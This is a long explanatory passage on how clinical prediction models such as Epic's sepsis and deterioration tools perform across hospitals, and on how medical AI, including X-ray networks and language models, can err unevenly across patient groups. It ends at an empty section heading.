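A model can perform differently at two hospitals in the same week for much the same reasons that its performance changes at one hospital over several years. The sepsis models of Epic Systems, the vendor whose alert Michigan switched off, are a good test case because researchers have evaluated them at many sites. Version 1, released in 2018, is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted patient features, and every customer gets the same weights. Version 2, released in 2022, combines many small decision trees, and each hospital can refit it to its own past patients, which is called localization or local tuning. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that in August 2025, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals used version 2, and more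 than 100 organizations still used version 1.

### The record of version 1

Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 for version 1 of its sepsis model, based on three sites. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) collected lower results from outside researchers. A 2021 study led by Andrew Wong at the University of Michigan found an AUROC of 0.63. At an alert threshold of 6, the model detected a third of the patients with sepsis, and 12% of its alerts were correct. In 2023, Lyons and colleagues tested version 1 in nine hospitals of one network and found AUROCs from 0.54, barely better than chance, to 0.72. The two lowest values came from the two hospitals where sepsis was most common, at about 12% of admissions. Prevalence alone does not change the AUROC, so these hospitals probably also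 had sicker patients, in whom sepsis is harder to distinguish.

One weakness of version 1 was its use of antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so the score could rise after clinicians had recognized the problem. Kamran and colleagues (2024) found that the AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than chance, when they counted only predictions made before treatment began.

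Patel and colleagues reviewed 22 studies covering more than 2.3 million patients and pooled the results for each Epic tool. The abstract gives 34 sites and the text gives 40, apparently because the tables list 40 results and some institutions supplied more than one. The pooled AUROC was 0.65 for version 1 of the sepsis tool and 0.79 for the deterioration index, which predicts death or an unplanned transfer to intensive care.

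### Heterogeneity

Statisticians call variation between studies beyond what chance would produce heterogeneity. To measure it, they calculate a quantity called Cochran's Q, which adds up the squared distance of each result from the pooled average and gives precise results more weight. If k studies all estimated the same true value, Q would be about k − 1. The statistic I² expresses the excess as a share of the total:

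I² = (Q − (k − 1)) / Q

For the 11 results on sepsis version 1, I² was 99.7%, which implies a Q of about 3,300. Chance alone would have produced a Q of about 10. I² was at least 93% for all five tools that Patel and colleagues could pool.

I² depends on the size of the studies as well as on how much the hospitals differ, so it can be high even when the differences are small. Suppose two very large hospitals have AUROCs of 0.70 and 0.72, each with a standard error of 0.002. Q is then 50 and I² is 98%, although few clinicians would notice the difference. The range of results is more informative. For the deterioration index, results ranged from 0.63 to 0.85 overall, and from 0.72 to 0.85 across seven hospitals in a single network. A hospital about to install the index therefore learns little from the average of 0.79 about how well it will perform there.

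The average of 0.65 for sepsis version 1 also describes only two organizations rather than American hospitals in general, despite the number of patients. Nine of the 11 results came from the network that Lyons and colleagues studied, and the other two came from the University of Michigan.

Epic replied to the meta-analysis in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*. A spokesperson noted that most of the studies had tested first-generation models and that the current sepsis model has localization built in. The spokesperson added that Epic also advises customers to validate models locally, meaning to test them on a hospital's own patients. The first point is fair, but it does little to reassure organizations still using version 1. Epic also cited Wong and colleagues' validation of version 2, which found better performance but still considerable variation.

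### Version 2 in four health systems

Wong and colleagues followed 227,091 emergency visits and hospital stays in four health systems after each had introduced version 2. Michigan and Oregon Health & Science University each contributed one large academic hospital that takes complex referrals. Emory, in Atlanta, contributed six academic and community hospitals. MetroHealth, in Cleveland, contributed a safety-net hospital, which treats many poor and uninsured patients. All four systems had tuned the model locally. To compare the sites, the researchers found the threshold at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases at each one.

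| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| Share with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning before sepsis, hours | 7.3 | 10.3 | 1.9 | 4.2 |

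Version 2 outperformed version 1 at every site. The researchers ran version 1 in the background on the same patients, and its AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across sites. The highest figure is slightly above the range Epic had reported, so version 1 does not perform poorly at every site.

The model had its highest AUROC at MetroHealth, where it ranked patients better than it did in Oregon. But only 20% of its alerts at MetroHealth were correct, compared with 26% in Oregon, because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth. If MetroHealth had Oregon's share of septic patients and the model's sensitivity and specificity there stayed the same, about half of its alerts would be correct.

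If all four systems adopted the threshold of 25 that Epic recommends for a first evaluation, Michigan would catch fewer than 60% of its cases, because it has to lower the threshold to 14 to reach 60%. The other three would catch more than 60% but would have more false alarms than the table implies. However, each site had tuned its own model, so the spread in thresholds from 14 to 37 doesn't show how much the threshold would have to vary for a single unmodified model.

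Patel and colleagues give the example of Epic's end-of-life index, which estimates the risk of death. At a threshold of 45, the index identified 63% of the patients who died in a Stanford study of people with metastatic cancer, but only 23% in a study of adults aged 65 or older in the southeastern United States. Its specificity was 70% among the cancer patients and 98% among the older adults. Few older people in the general population score above 45, so a threshold that suits an oncology clinic would miss most deaths among them.

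### Case mix

Wong and colleagues suggest that version 2 is better at recognizing sepsis that starts before a patient reaches the hospital than sepsis that develops during a stay. At Emory and MetroHealth, where the AUROC was highest, 72% and 60% of sepsis cases began in the emergency department, compared with 39% and 44% in Michigan and Oregon. Patients who develop sepsis after a week in the hospital often have other serious conditions that produce similar vital signs and laboratory results.

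*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern inside one organization. The researchers tested a locally trained version 2 on 198,494 encounters at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, in Massachusetts. For predicting sepsis within the next eight hours, the AUROC was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. The type of hospital mattered much less. Scored by encounter, the AUROC was 0.88 at the academic centers, 0.90 at the community hospitals and 0.89 at the two smallest hospitals.

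The AUROC can therefore change considerably depending on which patients a test includes. At Mass General Brigham it was 0.89 overall but only 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department. The gap arose because about two-thirds of all encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home, and hardly any of those patients had sepsis. Suppose a model ranks a septic patient above an admitted patient without sepsis 75% of the time and above a patient who went home 95% of the time. If two-thirds of the patients without sepsis went home, the AUROC is about 0.88. If only a fifth did, the same model's AUROC is 0.79.

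This probably explains some of the difference between Wong's four sites. The median encounter lasted 0.2 days at Emory and MetroHealth, compared with 0.9 days in Michigan and 1.25 days in Oregon. The samples with the highest AUROCs thus included many short visits by people who were easy to tell apart from septic patients.

### The definition of sepsis

No single laboratory test establishes that a patient has sepsis, so researchers need a rule for finding cases in the records. Dutta and colleagues compared three such rules on the same patients and scores. Sepsis-3, which developers used to train version 2, combines suspected infection with a worsening score for organ function. SEP-1, the basis of hospital quality reporting to Medicare, requires organ dysfunction and signs of inflammation. The Adult Sepsis Event, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention designed for surveillance,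 requires organ dysfunction and sustained antibiotic treatment.

| | Sepsis-3 | SEP-1 | Adult Sepsis Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of encounters with sepsis | 2.9% | 1.2% | 2.0% |
| AUROC | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| Positive predictive value | 11.4% | 6.8% | 5.9% |
| Median warning, hours | 3.4 | 4.5 | 1.4 |

Changing the rule moved the AUROC by 0.09, almost as much as the difference of 0.10 between Wong's best and worst sites. The model looks best under SEP-1 by AUROC but best under Sepsis-3 by the share of alerts that were correct, partly because Sepsis-3 counts more than twice as many cases. The threshold in the last two rows of the table is not the same for every rule (it was 9 for Sepsis-3), but Dutta and colleagues found that the share of correct alerts was highest under Sepsis-3 at every threshold. A hospital can't meaningfully compare its result with a published one unless both are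 based on the same rule.

All four systems in the study by Wong and colleagues used Sepsis-3, so the choice between these three rules does not explain their differences. But two studies that both cite Sepsis-3 may not count the same patients. Wong and colleagues required a two-point rise on the full organ failure score, which uses laboratory results. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) used a shorter bedside version of that score in their preprint, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

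### Blood tests, treatment and local tuning

Version 2 can't give a reliable score in a patient's first hour without a complete blood count, a routine test that some hospitals run faster than others. Wong and colleagues followed Epic's advice and excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without a blood count. This removed 10% of sepsis cases at Emory, 15% in Oregon, 20% at MetroHealth and 30% in Michigan. The sensitivity of 60% applies only to the remaining cases, and if we count the excluded patients as missed, the model flagged about 54% of all sepsis cases at Emory and 42% in Michigan. Faster laboratory testing could narrow that gap without changing the model.

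Clinicians' actions also affect measured performance, as they did with version 1. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, version 2's AUROC fell slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. At Mass General Brigham, the Sepsis-3 AUROC changed little when the researchers counted only scores from before blood cultures or antibiotics, but it dropped from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first lactate order. Doctors check lactate, a blood marker, when they suspect sepsis, so much of the model's apparent accuracy there may have come from scores produced after clinicians had begun to suspect it.

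The evidence that local tuning improves performance is weaker than the advice to do it might suggest. Tuttle and colleagues tested version 2 without tuning in three hospitals of the Tufts Medicine system, near Boston, and found an AUROC of 0.86 by hospitalization. That is close to the tuned model's 0.89 at Mass General Brigham and well within the range of Wong's four tuned sites. These studies differed in patients and methods, so comparing them can't show whether tuning helps. A fair test would run the tuned and untuned models on the same patients, which none of these studies did.

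### One score per stay or every score

The sepsis models calculate a new score every 15 minutes, so a patient who stays a week has several hundred. Most studies reduce these to one number per stay, usually the highest score before sepsis began or, in patients without sepsis, the highest of the whole stay. This tests whether the model ever flagged the patient in time, but a nurse needs to know whether the current alert means that the patient will soon develop sepsis.

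Tuttle and colleagues evaluated sepsis scores by stay and by prediction, using the same 31,951 hospitalizations. By stay, they used each patient's highest score in the eight hours before sepsis, or the highest of the whole stay if the patient never had it. By prediction, they took the highest score of the past two hours, every hour from two hours after admission, and checked whether sepsis followed within eight hours. The AUROC was 0.86 by stay and 0.62 by prediction. At a threshold of 25, there were six false alerts for each correct one by stay and 24 by prediction.

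The researchers argue that the usual method overstates the model's performance. It discards false alarms that septic patients triggered more than eight hours before onset. Patients without sepsis also have fewer chances to trigger a false alarm because they tend to have short stays, with a median of about five hours compared with nearly seven days for septic patients.

Other studies found a smaller drop. When scored by prediction, the model had an AUROC of 0.84 at Mass General Brigham over eight hours and between 0.75 and 0.86 at Wong's sites over four hours. This may be because Tuttle's team left out the first two hours, when alerts were most frequent, and compared patients at the same point in their stay. Scoring by prediction left the gap between Wong's best and worst sites about the same, at 0.11. Differences in scoring can therefore explain why two studies disagree, but not why the model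 did worse at Michigan than at MetroHealth in the same study.

A model's measured accuracy also depends on the time window within which sepsis must occur for an alert to count as correct. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model in 2 county emergency departments* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) examined 7,183 encounters in Houston with an alert from version 1 of the model. Only 7.6% of the alerts were correct if sepsis had to follow within six hours, but 31.4% were correct if it could occur at any time during the stay. In half of the septic patients with an alert, the alert came after sepsis had begun, and the longer window counted these late alerts as correct.

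### The deterioration index in 11 hospitals

Hospitals install models to improve patient outcomes, which AUROC does not measure. A 2026 *NEJM AI* study of 23,132 high-risk patients examined outcomes after RWJBarnabas Health, a New Jersey hospital system, introduced Epic's deterioration index in 11 hospitals. RWJBarnabas Health (2026) reported in a press release that 23.1% of such patients died in the hospital before the change and 18.6% afterward. After adjustment for risk, the odds of death were 18% lower.

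The hospitals first piloted the index at one academic center, trained clinicians and worked out how and when to deliver alerts. The index then updated every 15 minutes and notified a rapid response team, critical care staff who come to the bedside, whenever a patient reached the highest risk category. According to Pennic (2026), in *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams*, that category began at a score of 60. The share of high-risk stays with a rapid response visit rose from 25.3% to 37.5%, while transfers to intensive care did not increase significantly.

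If the program caused the whole difference, it prevented about one death for every 22 high-risk patients, which would be a large benefit. But the figures compare patients before and after the rollout, without random assignment to the program or usual care, so anything else that improved over the same period would count in the program's favor. The odds of death fell by about 24% in the raw data and 18% after adjustment, which suggests that the later patients were somewhat less ill to begin with. Differences that the adjustment missed could explain more of the fall. The score also determined who counted as high-risk. If trained nurses recorded vital signs more often, more patients with mild illness might have reached a score of 60, and the group's death rate would have fallen even if no patient fared better.

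An older study of the same index, *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024), had a stronger design. It used regression discontinuity, which compares patients just above an alert threshold with patients just below it. The two groups should be almost equally ill, but only one triggers the alert. Among 9,938 patients at one academic center, the study found that the alert program lowered the risk of a rapid response call, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiopulmonary arrest by 10.4 percentage points. Both this result and the one from New Jersey support the idea that the index can be useful, but they don't replicate each other, because the 2024 study counted a rapid response call as a bad outcome, whereas the New Jersey program helped patients through more of these calls.

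A hospital that chose tools by AUROC alone might have rejected the deterioration index, whose pooled value is only 0.79. But even a mediocre ranking can be useful if it sends a skilled team to patients nobody was watching. Ranking patients well doesn't help if the ward already knows who is at risk. The New Jersey study does not show that the index ranked patients well, or that a simpler score connected to the same teams would have saved fewer lives. Favorable before-and-after results are also too common to settle whether a tool works. Dutta and colleagues cite one in which the odds of death from sepsis fell by 44% after a hospital introduced alerts from sepsis version 1, but they warn that the hospital may simply have begun to record milder cases. Wong and colleagues did not measure version 2's effect on deaths.

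### How a hospital validates a model

Patel and colleagues advise hospitals to run a model silently before using it, with the software calculating scores but showing them to nobody. This also prevents alerts from changing the outcomes the hospital uses to judge the model. Silent running is not always possible, as Wong's four systems already relied on sepsis alerts and could not turn them off for a test.

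A team at Mass General Brigham matched each input in Epic's sepsis model to the corresponding item in its own records, then trained the model on about 250,000 encounters from the first five months of 2023 (Epic recommends at least 35,000). From March to August 2024, the model scored every adult patient in the hospitals without showing clinicians the results. The team defined sepsis in advance and read 35 randomly selected patient records to check that its queries found the right cases. It then measured how well the model ranked patients by risk, its calibration, the share of alerts that were correct and how early they came. It did this separately for different units and patient groups, and checked whether performance declined from week to week.

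The hospital then has to choose a threshold. Patel and colleagues recommend choosing it by net benefit, which puts caught cases and false alarms on one scale:

net benefit = (correct alerts − w × false alerts) / encounters

The weight w is the harm of a needless assessment relative to the benefit of catching a case. If staff would accept ten needless assessments to catch one septic patient, w is 1/10. At a threshold of 9, the Mass General Brigham model would produce about 24 correct and 187 false alerts per 1,000 encounters. With w at 1/10, the net benefit is equivalent to catching about five cases with no false alerts. If staff would accept only five needless assessments per septic patient caught, w is 1/5 and the net benefit is about minus 13, which is worse than having no alerts.

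The answer can differ between parts of the same hospital. For patients admitted from the emergency department, Dutta and colleagues found that a threshold of 18 gave the best balance between sensitivity and specificity. It would produce about 70 correct and 287 false alerts per 1,000 such patients. Even if a false alert counts one-fifth as much as a correct one (w = 1/5), the net benefit is about plus 13. But more than a third of these patients would trigger an alert, so the hospital needs enough staff to respond.

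Many hospitals silence repeated alerts for some hours to limit alert fatigue, and this setting needs testing too. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence after each alert, the AUROC by prediction fell from 0.62 to 0.53 because early false alarms blocked later alerts that would have been correct.

The number of patients needed to test a model depends mainly on how many have the outcome. The minimum of 200 patients with the outcome given earlier applies only to calibration. In Tuttle and colleagues' results, the margin of error for the AUROC was about ±0.01 with 1,049 sepsis cases and about ±0.05 with the 54 cases among patients under 34. If a model's true sensitivity is 60%, a test with 100 cases has a margin of about ±10 percentage points, and one with 200 cases about ±7. Reducing the margin to ±5 points takes about 370 cases, or roughly 11,000 encounters at the 3.3% sepsis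 rate in the Tufts hospitals.

Large systems see that many patients within weeks or months. The two small critical access hospitals in the Mass General Brigham study had 102 sepsis cases between them in five and a half months. At that rate, each would need more than three years to collect 370 cases, and by then its patients, tests or coding rules might have changed. A small hospital could pool its results with those of similar hospitals, but it would then have to assume the model works equally well in all of them.

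## Errors that fall unevenly on groups of patients

A hospital can test a model on thousands of its own patients and still not notice that it works badly for some of them. Suppose 1,000 patients have a disease. The model detects it in 810 of the 900 patients in a large group, a sensitivity of 90%, but in only 60 of the 100 in a small group, a sensitivity of 60%. Its overall sensitivity of 87% seems acceptable, yet it misses patients in the small group four times as often. Even if it detected the disease in nobody in the small group, its overall sensitivity would still be 81%.

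A model may make more errors on one group of patients because its training data included too few examples from that group. Training reduces the model's total error, and a group that supplies a tenth of the records contributes only about a tenth of that total. If a disease looks different in that group, learning the difference reduces the total error only slightly.

Measurements can also be less accurate for one group than for another. A pulse oximeter estimates blood oxygen by shining light through the skin. If an oximeter read three points too high in patients with dark skin, a true value of 89% would enter the record as 92%. A model using that reading could underestimate how ill these patients were, and adding more records with the same error would not necessarily correct the problem.

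### Cost as a stand-in for illness

Developers often can't measure what they care about, so they train a model to predict something easier to measure. Label choice bias arises when this substitute misstates one group's needs. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-known case, a commercial algorithm that selected patients for care management programs, which give people with complex needs extra nursing and primary care. By industry estimates, tools of this kind scored about 200 million people in the United States each year.

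The researchers compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one academic hospital with their health in the following year. The system automatically identified patients for enrollment if they scored above the 97th percentile. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anemia than White patients with the same score.

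The algorithm studied by Obermeyer and colleagues predicted medical costs, not illness. Care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, which the researchers attribute to barriers to care and to how the health system treats Black patients. The score predicted costs about equally well for both groups. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, later care cost $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients, so an audit comparing predicted with actual costs would have found little wrong. Leaving race out of the algorithm's inputs did not prevent the bias.

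Obermeyer and colleagues then trained new models on the hospital's data. One predicted total cost, and 14.1% of the patients in its top 3% of scores were Black. Another predicted the number of chronic conditions that flared up, and the share was 26.7%. The second model was somewhat worse at finding expensive patients, since its top 3% accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the cost model. In a separate simulation, the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, which raised the Black share of patients above the cutoff from 17.7% to 46.5%. The 46.5% figure overstates what a better prediction target alone could achieve, because the simulation used patients' actual health in the year the algorithm was meant to predict.

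The manufacturer repeated the analysis on nearly 3.7 million commercially insured patients and confirmed the bias, according to Becker's Hospital Review. Even a newer type of model that predicted cost more accurately would have this problem, because it would still be predicting cost.

### Missed disease on chest X-rays

Underdiagnosis occurs when a model classifies a sick patient as healthy. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks on three public collections of chest X-rays and on a combined set of 707,626 images. They measured how often a network predicted "no finding" for a patient whose record listed a disease. In MIMIC-CXR, a collection from Boston, this happened more often to women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients with Medicaid, US public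 insurance for people on low incomes. Patients who belonged to two of these groups were often underdiagnosed at even higher rates. For example, the networks underdiagnosed Hispanic women more often than white women.

Women supplied 48% of the Boston images, so a shortage of examples does not explain why the networks missed their diseases more often. The networks also raised fewer false alarms in the groups with more missed diagnoses, whereas a network that was simply less accurate for a group would raise more. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues see this as evidence of selective underdiagnosis. But the same pattern can arise when a group has less disease, because its scores tend to be lower and fewer of its patients cross a threshold set for all groups. A much smaller share of patients under 20 were sick, so this probably explains part of the gap between age groups.

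The labels may also have contributed. Software extracted them from radiologists' reports, and Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues warn that nobody had examined whether the software worked equally well for all groups. If radiologists overlook a disease more often in women, a network can learn to do the same, and a test against the same labels will count its mistakes as correct answers.

Newer models have not eliminated these gaps. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) tested a foundation model trained on images and text. On the Boston X-rays, underdiagnosis rates differed by about 20 percentage points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40.

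### Why measures of fairness conflict

Counting missed cases by group assumes that sick patients should have the same chance of detection whatever group they belong to. The standard of equal error rates also requires the same chance of a false alarm for healthy patients in every group. Calibration within groups is a different standard. It requires, for example, that 60% of the patients given a predicted risk of 60% have the disease, whichever group they are in. When a disease is more common in one group than in another, a model generally can't meet both standards.

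Suppose a model gives every patient a risk of either 10% or 60% and triggers an alert at 60%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a predicted risk of 60% | 500 (300 ill) | 100 (60 ill) |
| Patients with a predicted risk of 10% | 500 (50 ill) | 900 (90 ill) |
| Prevalence | 35% | 15% |
| Sensitivity | 86% | 40% |
| Share of healthy patients with a false alarm | 31% | 5% |

The predicted risks are exactly right in both groups, but the model misses 60% of the ill patients in group B and only 14% of those in group A. To catch 86% in group B as well, the hospital would have to flag about 690 more patients whose risk is only 10%. It could also equalize sensitivity by not flagging some high-risk patients in group A, so that it caught only 40% of the ill patients there, but it would then miss another 160 ill people without helping anyone in group B.

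Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that the conflict is general. They replaced equal error rates with a related condition, that ill patients have the same average score in both groups and healthy patients do too. Let p be a group's prevalence, x the average score of its ill members and y the average score of its healthy members. Calibration makes the average score in the group equal to its prevalence:

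px + (1 − p)y = p, and therefore y / (1 − x) = p / (1 − p)

When a risk score is calibrated within each of two patient groups, its average in each group equals the prevalence of the disease there. If the average score among patients with the disease is also the same in both groups, and so is the average among patients without it, then prevalence must be equal too. The only exception is perfect prediction, where every patient with the disease scores 1 and every patient without it scores 0. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a model can come close to meeting all three conditions only if prevalence is nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect.

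The proof does not establish which standard a hospital should give up. If an alert leads to a cheap and harmless check, unequal detection may matter most. If a program has limited places, as in the study by Obermeyer and colleagues, a given score should correspond to the same level of need in each group. Some gaps are not caused by this conflict. A model that ranks patients in one group poorly because of faulty measurements could improve for that group without becoming worse for other groups.

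### Fairness at a second hospital

X-ray models can rely on demographic shortcuts, which are signs of a patient's age, sex or race that correlate with a diagnosis in the training data. Such signs are hard to remove. *Possible Bias in Supervised Deep Learning Algorithms for CT Lung Nodule Detection* describes work by Banerjee and colleagues in which networks predicted patients' self-reported race from several types of medical image, even after the researchers degraded the images so much that experts could no longer recognize them as medical.

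Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, asked whether correcting for these shortcuts at one hospital keeps a model fair at others. They trained 3,456 networks on the Boston X-rays to detect an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs, a collapsed lung or the absence of any finding. They varied the training methods and settings, including some methods designed to reduce gaps between groups. They then tested the networks on five other X-ray collections, from California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam.

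Yang and colleagues froze each network's internal features and trained a simple classifier to predict age, sex or race from them, to measure how much demographic information the network had picked up. Networks whose features contained more of this information tended to have larger gaps between groups in how often they missed disease, with correlations between 0.59 and 0.82 in the cases they report. The researchers acknowledge that this doesn't prove the networks used the information. With standard training, gaps between age groups reached 30 percentage points. Methods that discouraged shortcuts could close the gaps in Boston with little loss of AUROC, but fairer networks often had larger differences in calibration between groups, as expected from the proof by Kleinberg and colleagues.

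The improvement often did not carry over to the other collections. Networks with a higher AUROC in Boston also tended to have a higher AUROC elsewhere, but fairness was much less predictable. In five of the 16 combinations of diagnosis and demographic attribute examined, networks that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere, and in another three the relationship was only weakly positive. The correlation between fairness in Boston and fairness elsewhere was 0.98 for fluid around the lungs and age, but −0.50 for a collapsed lung and the combination of sex and race.

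A gap can open at a new hospital because the change of setting harms one group more than another:

gap at the new hospital = gap at the old hospital + (change for group 1 − change for group 2)

One network trained in California missed disease equally often in men and women there. On the Boston X-rays, its rate of missed disease rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, creating a gap of about three points. A hospital that relied on the developer's fairness test would not have known about this gap.

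Yang and colleagues also looked for a way to choose a model before seeing any data from the new hospital. Picking the networks whose features contained the least information about patients' demographics worked best. On average, this led to smaller gaps elsewhere than picking the network that was fairest in Boston, though it does not guarantee fairness at any particular hospital. All the networks were of one older design, so the gaps may differ in size in current models. *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) cites work by Schrouff and colleagues, who reached the same main conclusion, that a system that seems fair in one population may not be fair in another after a data shift.

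### The same case with a different patient

Researchers can test a language model for bias by giving it the same case repeatedly and changing only the patient's description. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025) describes a study of nine models and 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 versions of the patient's background. The models recommended CT or MRI scans more often for high-income patients and advised no further testing more often for low-income patients. They also recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times as often for LGBTQIA+ patients as for other groups, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*.

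In *New Model, Old Risks?*, the same team (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-5 on 500 cases and found it no better than GPT-4o in this respect. GPT-5 recommended mental health screening in every case for several LGBTQIA+ groups, while GPT-4o recommended it in 41% to 73% of cases for comparable groups.

In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) tested five language models on 9,346 pairs of emergency cases based on Boston records. The cases in each pair differed only in the patient's gender and first name. Depending on the model, the urgency ratings differed in 9.9% to 43.8% of the pairs. When they differed, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave the woman the less urgent rating about twice as often as the man, and Gemini-3-Flash did so about a third more often. Nemotron-3-Super, whose ratings differed most often, slightly favored women.

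A changed answer is not necessarily a sign of bias, because language models can answer the same question differently on different occasions. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, ran identical cases repeatedly through six models and found that between 2.5% and 23.7% of pairs of answers disagreed. They also showed that, for a yes-or-no decision about a given case,

expected share of changed answers = share that changes anyway + (difference in probability)²

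A model might recommend admission 50% of the time for a man and 60% of the time for an otherwise identical woman. Running the same case twice would give different answers 49% of the time, averaged over the two versions. Changing the patient's sex between runs would give different answers 50% of the time. This substantial bias raises the rate of changed answers by only one percentage point, so a rate no higher than the model's usual instability is not evidence of fairness. A better test counts how often answers change in each direction, as *EQUITRIAGE* does when it compares women and men.

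Other tests have found no bias. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) varied the patient's race and sex in pain cases across 24 configurations of 17 models. In the larger of its two studies, none of 1,386 comparisons remained significant after correction for the number of tests. The estimates for opioid decisions were less precise, and the smaller study could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points. The choice of model and settings made a much larger difference than race or sex. Given the same White male patient, some configurations chose the higher opioid dose in 6% of their responses and others in 93%.

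These results don't contradict the evidence of bias in triage and mental health, because the tasks and models were different. A finding about one task may not hold for another, or for newer models. All these studies used written cases, so they don't show how often clinicians would have followed a biased recommendation or how many patients it would have harmed.

### Comparing the remedies

Collecting more varied data can help if the problem is a shortage of examples. In the study by Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues, however, networks trained on all three collections together still missed disease most often in women and patients under 20. If the target is wrong, as it was for the care management algorithm, developers have to change it.

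A hospital could instead set a different alert threshold for each group. In the example, a lower threshold for group B would catch more of its ill patients but cause many more false alarms. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues object that the number of thresholds grows quickly as groups overlap. Covering every combination of the two sexes, five age bands, six racial categories and three types of insurance in their study would require 180 thresholds, and many of the groups would be too small to set one accurately. If a model ranks patients less accurately in one group, equalizing both types of error may require deliberately making its results worse for another. Staff would also need to know each patient's group when the alert fires, and anti-discrimination law may restrict the practice.

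Subgroup recalibration adjusts the predicted risks in each group to match how often the outcome occurs there, so that a single alert threshold corresponds to the same risk for everyone. But it normally doesn't change how patients within a group are ranked by risk, so it can't help a model distinguish ill from healthy patients there, and error rates may still differ between groups. By the standard that Alkan and colleagues cite, recalibration would also require at least 200 patients with the outcome and 200 without it in each group.

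If nobody has tested a model on a group of patients, a hospital can withhold it from that group. This is fairly simple when the group is defined by age, such as children when the model has been tested only on adults. It is harder when the group is defined by race, which may be missing from the record. Withholding the model avoids unknown errors, but it also denies patients any benefit from the model and leaves them dependent on clinicians, who may also underdiagnose some groups. Withholding is therefore most useful as a temporary measure while the hospital runs the model on these patients without showing clinicians the output, and checks the results.

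### Race as an input

Supporters of including race argue that a model without it can estimate risk incorrectly. Suppose two racial groups of equal size have identical records, but one has a true risk of 20% and the other 10% because of unrecorded differences in housing and earlier care. A model without race would give everyone a risk of 15%. With an alert threshold of 18%, it would flag nobody, even though the first group's risk is above the threshold. Including race could let the model predict both risks correctly. Leaving race out also does not ensure equal treatment, as the care management algorithm showed, and a network that reads X-rays may infer race from the image anyway.

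Opponents reply that race in this example only stands in for housing and earlier care, and that hospitals should record those directly. Racial categories also have unclear boundaries. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues note that how people identify their own race can vary with age, socioeconomic status and acculturation. If the training labels understate illness in one group, a model given patients' race can learn to give that group lower scores, which would reproduce past undertreatment more precisely.

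Yang and colleagues distinguish between demographic features that cause disease directly and those that affect it through other conditions. Sex directly affects breast cancer risk, so removing it from a model would be a mistake. Race may affect disease indirectly, for example through socioeconomic status, and this link can vary between places and over time. Yang and colleagues leave it to those who deploy the model to decide whether to use such proxies.

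This variation is a strong reason for caution about including race in a model that needs to be resilient. If the two groups in the example had the same risk in another city, a model that had learned to treat race as a sign of risk would make errors there that a model without race would avoid. Including race might still be justified if it improves a hospital's predictions and no better measure is available, but the hospital would have to check this on data from its own patients. A hospital that excludes race from the inputs still needs to record it to compare the model's errors between racial groups.

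Hiding demographic information from language models has had mixed results. In *EQUITRIAGE*, removing name, age and gender reduced Gemini-3-Flash's share of changed ratings from 11.7% to 0.5%, with little loss of agreement with human triage. The same step removed DeepSeek-V3.1's tendency to rate women as less urgent, but some of that tendency remained when age was left in. Age often matters clinically, so hiding it from a triage model could do harm that a test of gender bias would not detect.

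### What subgroup audits cannot detect

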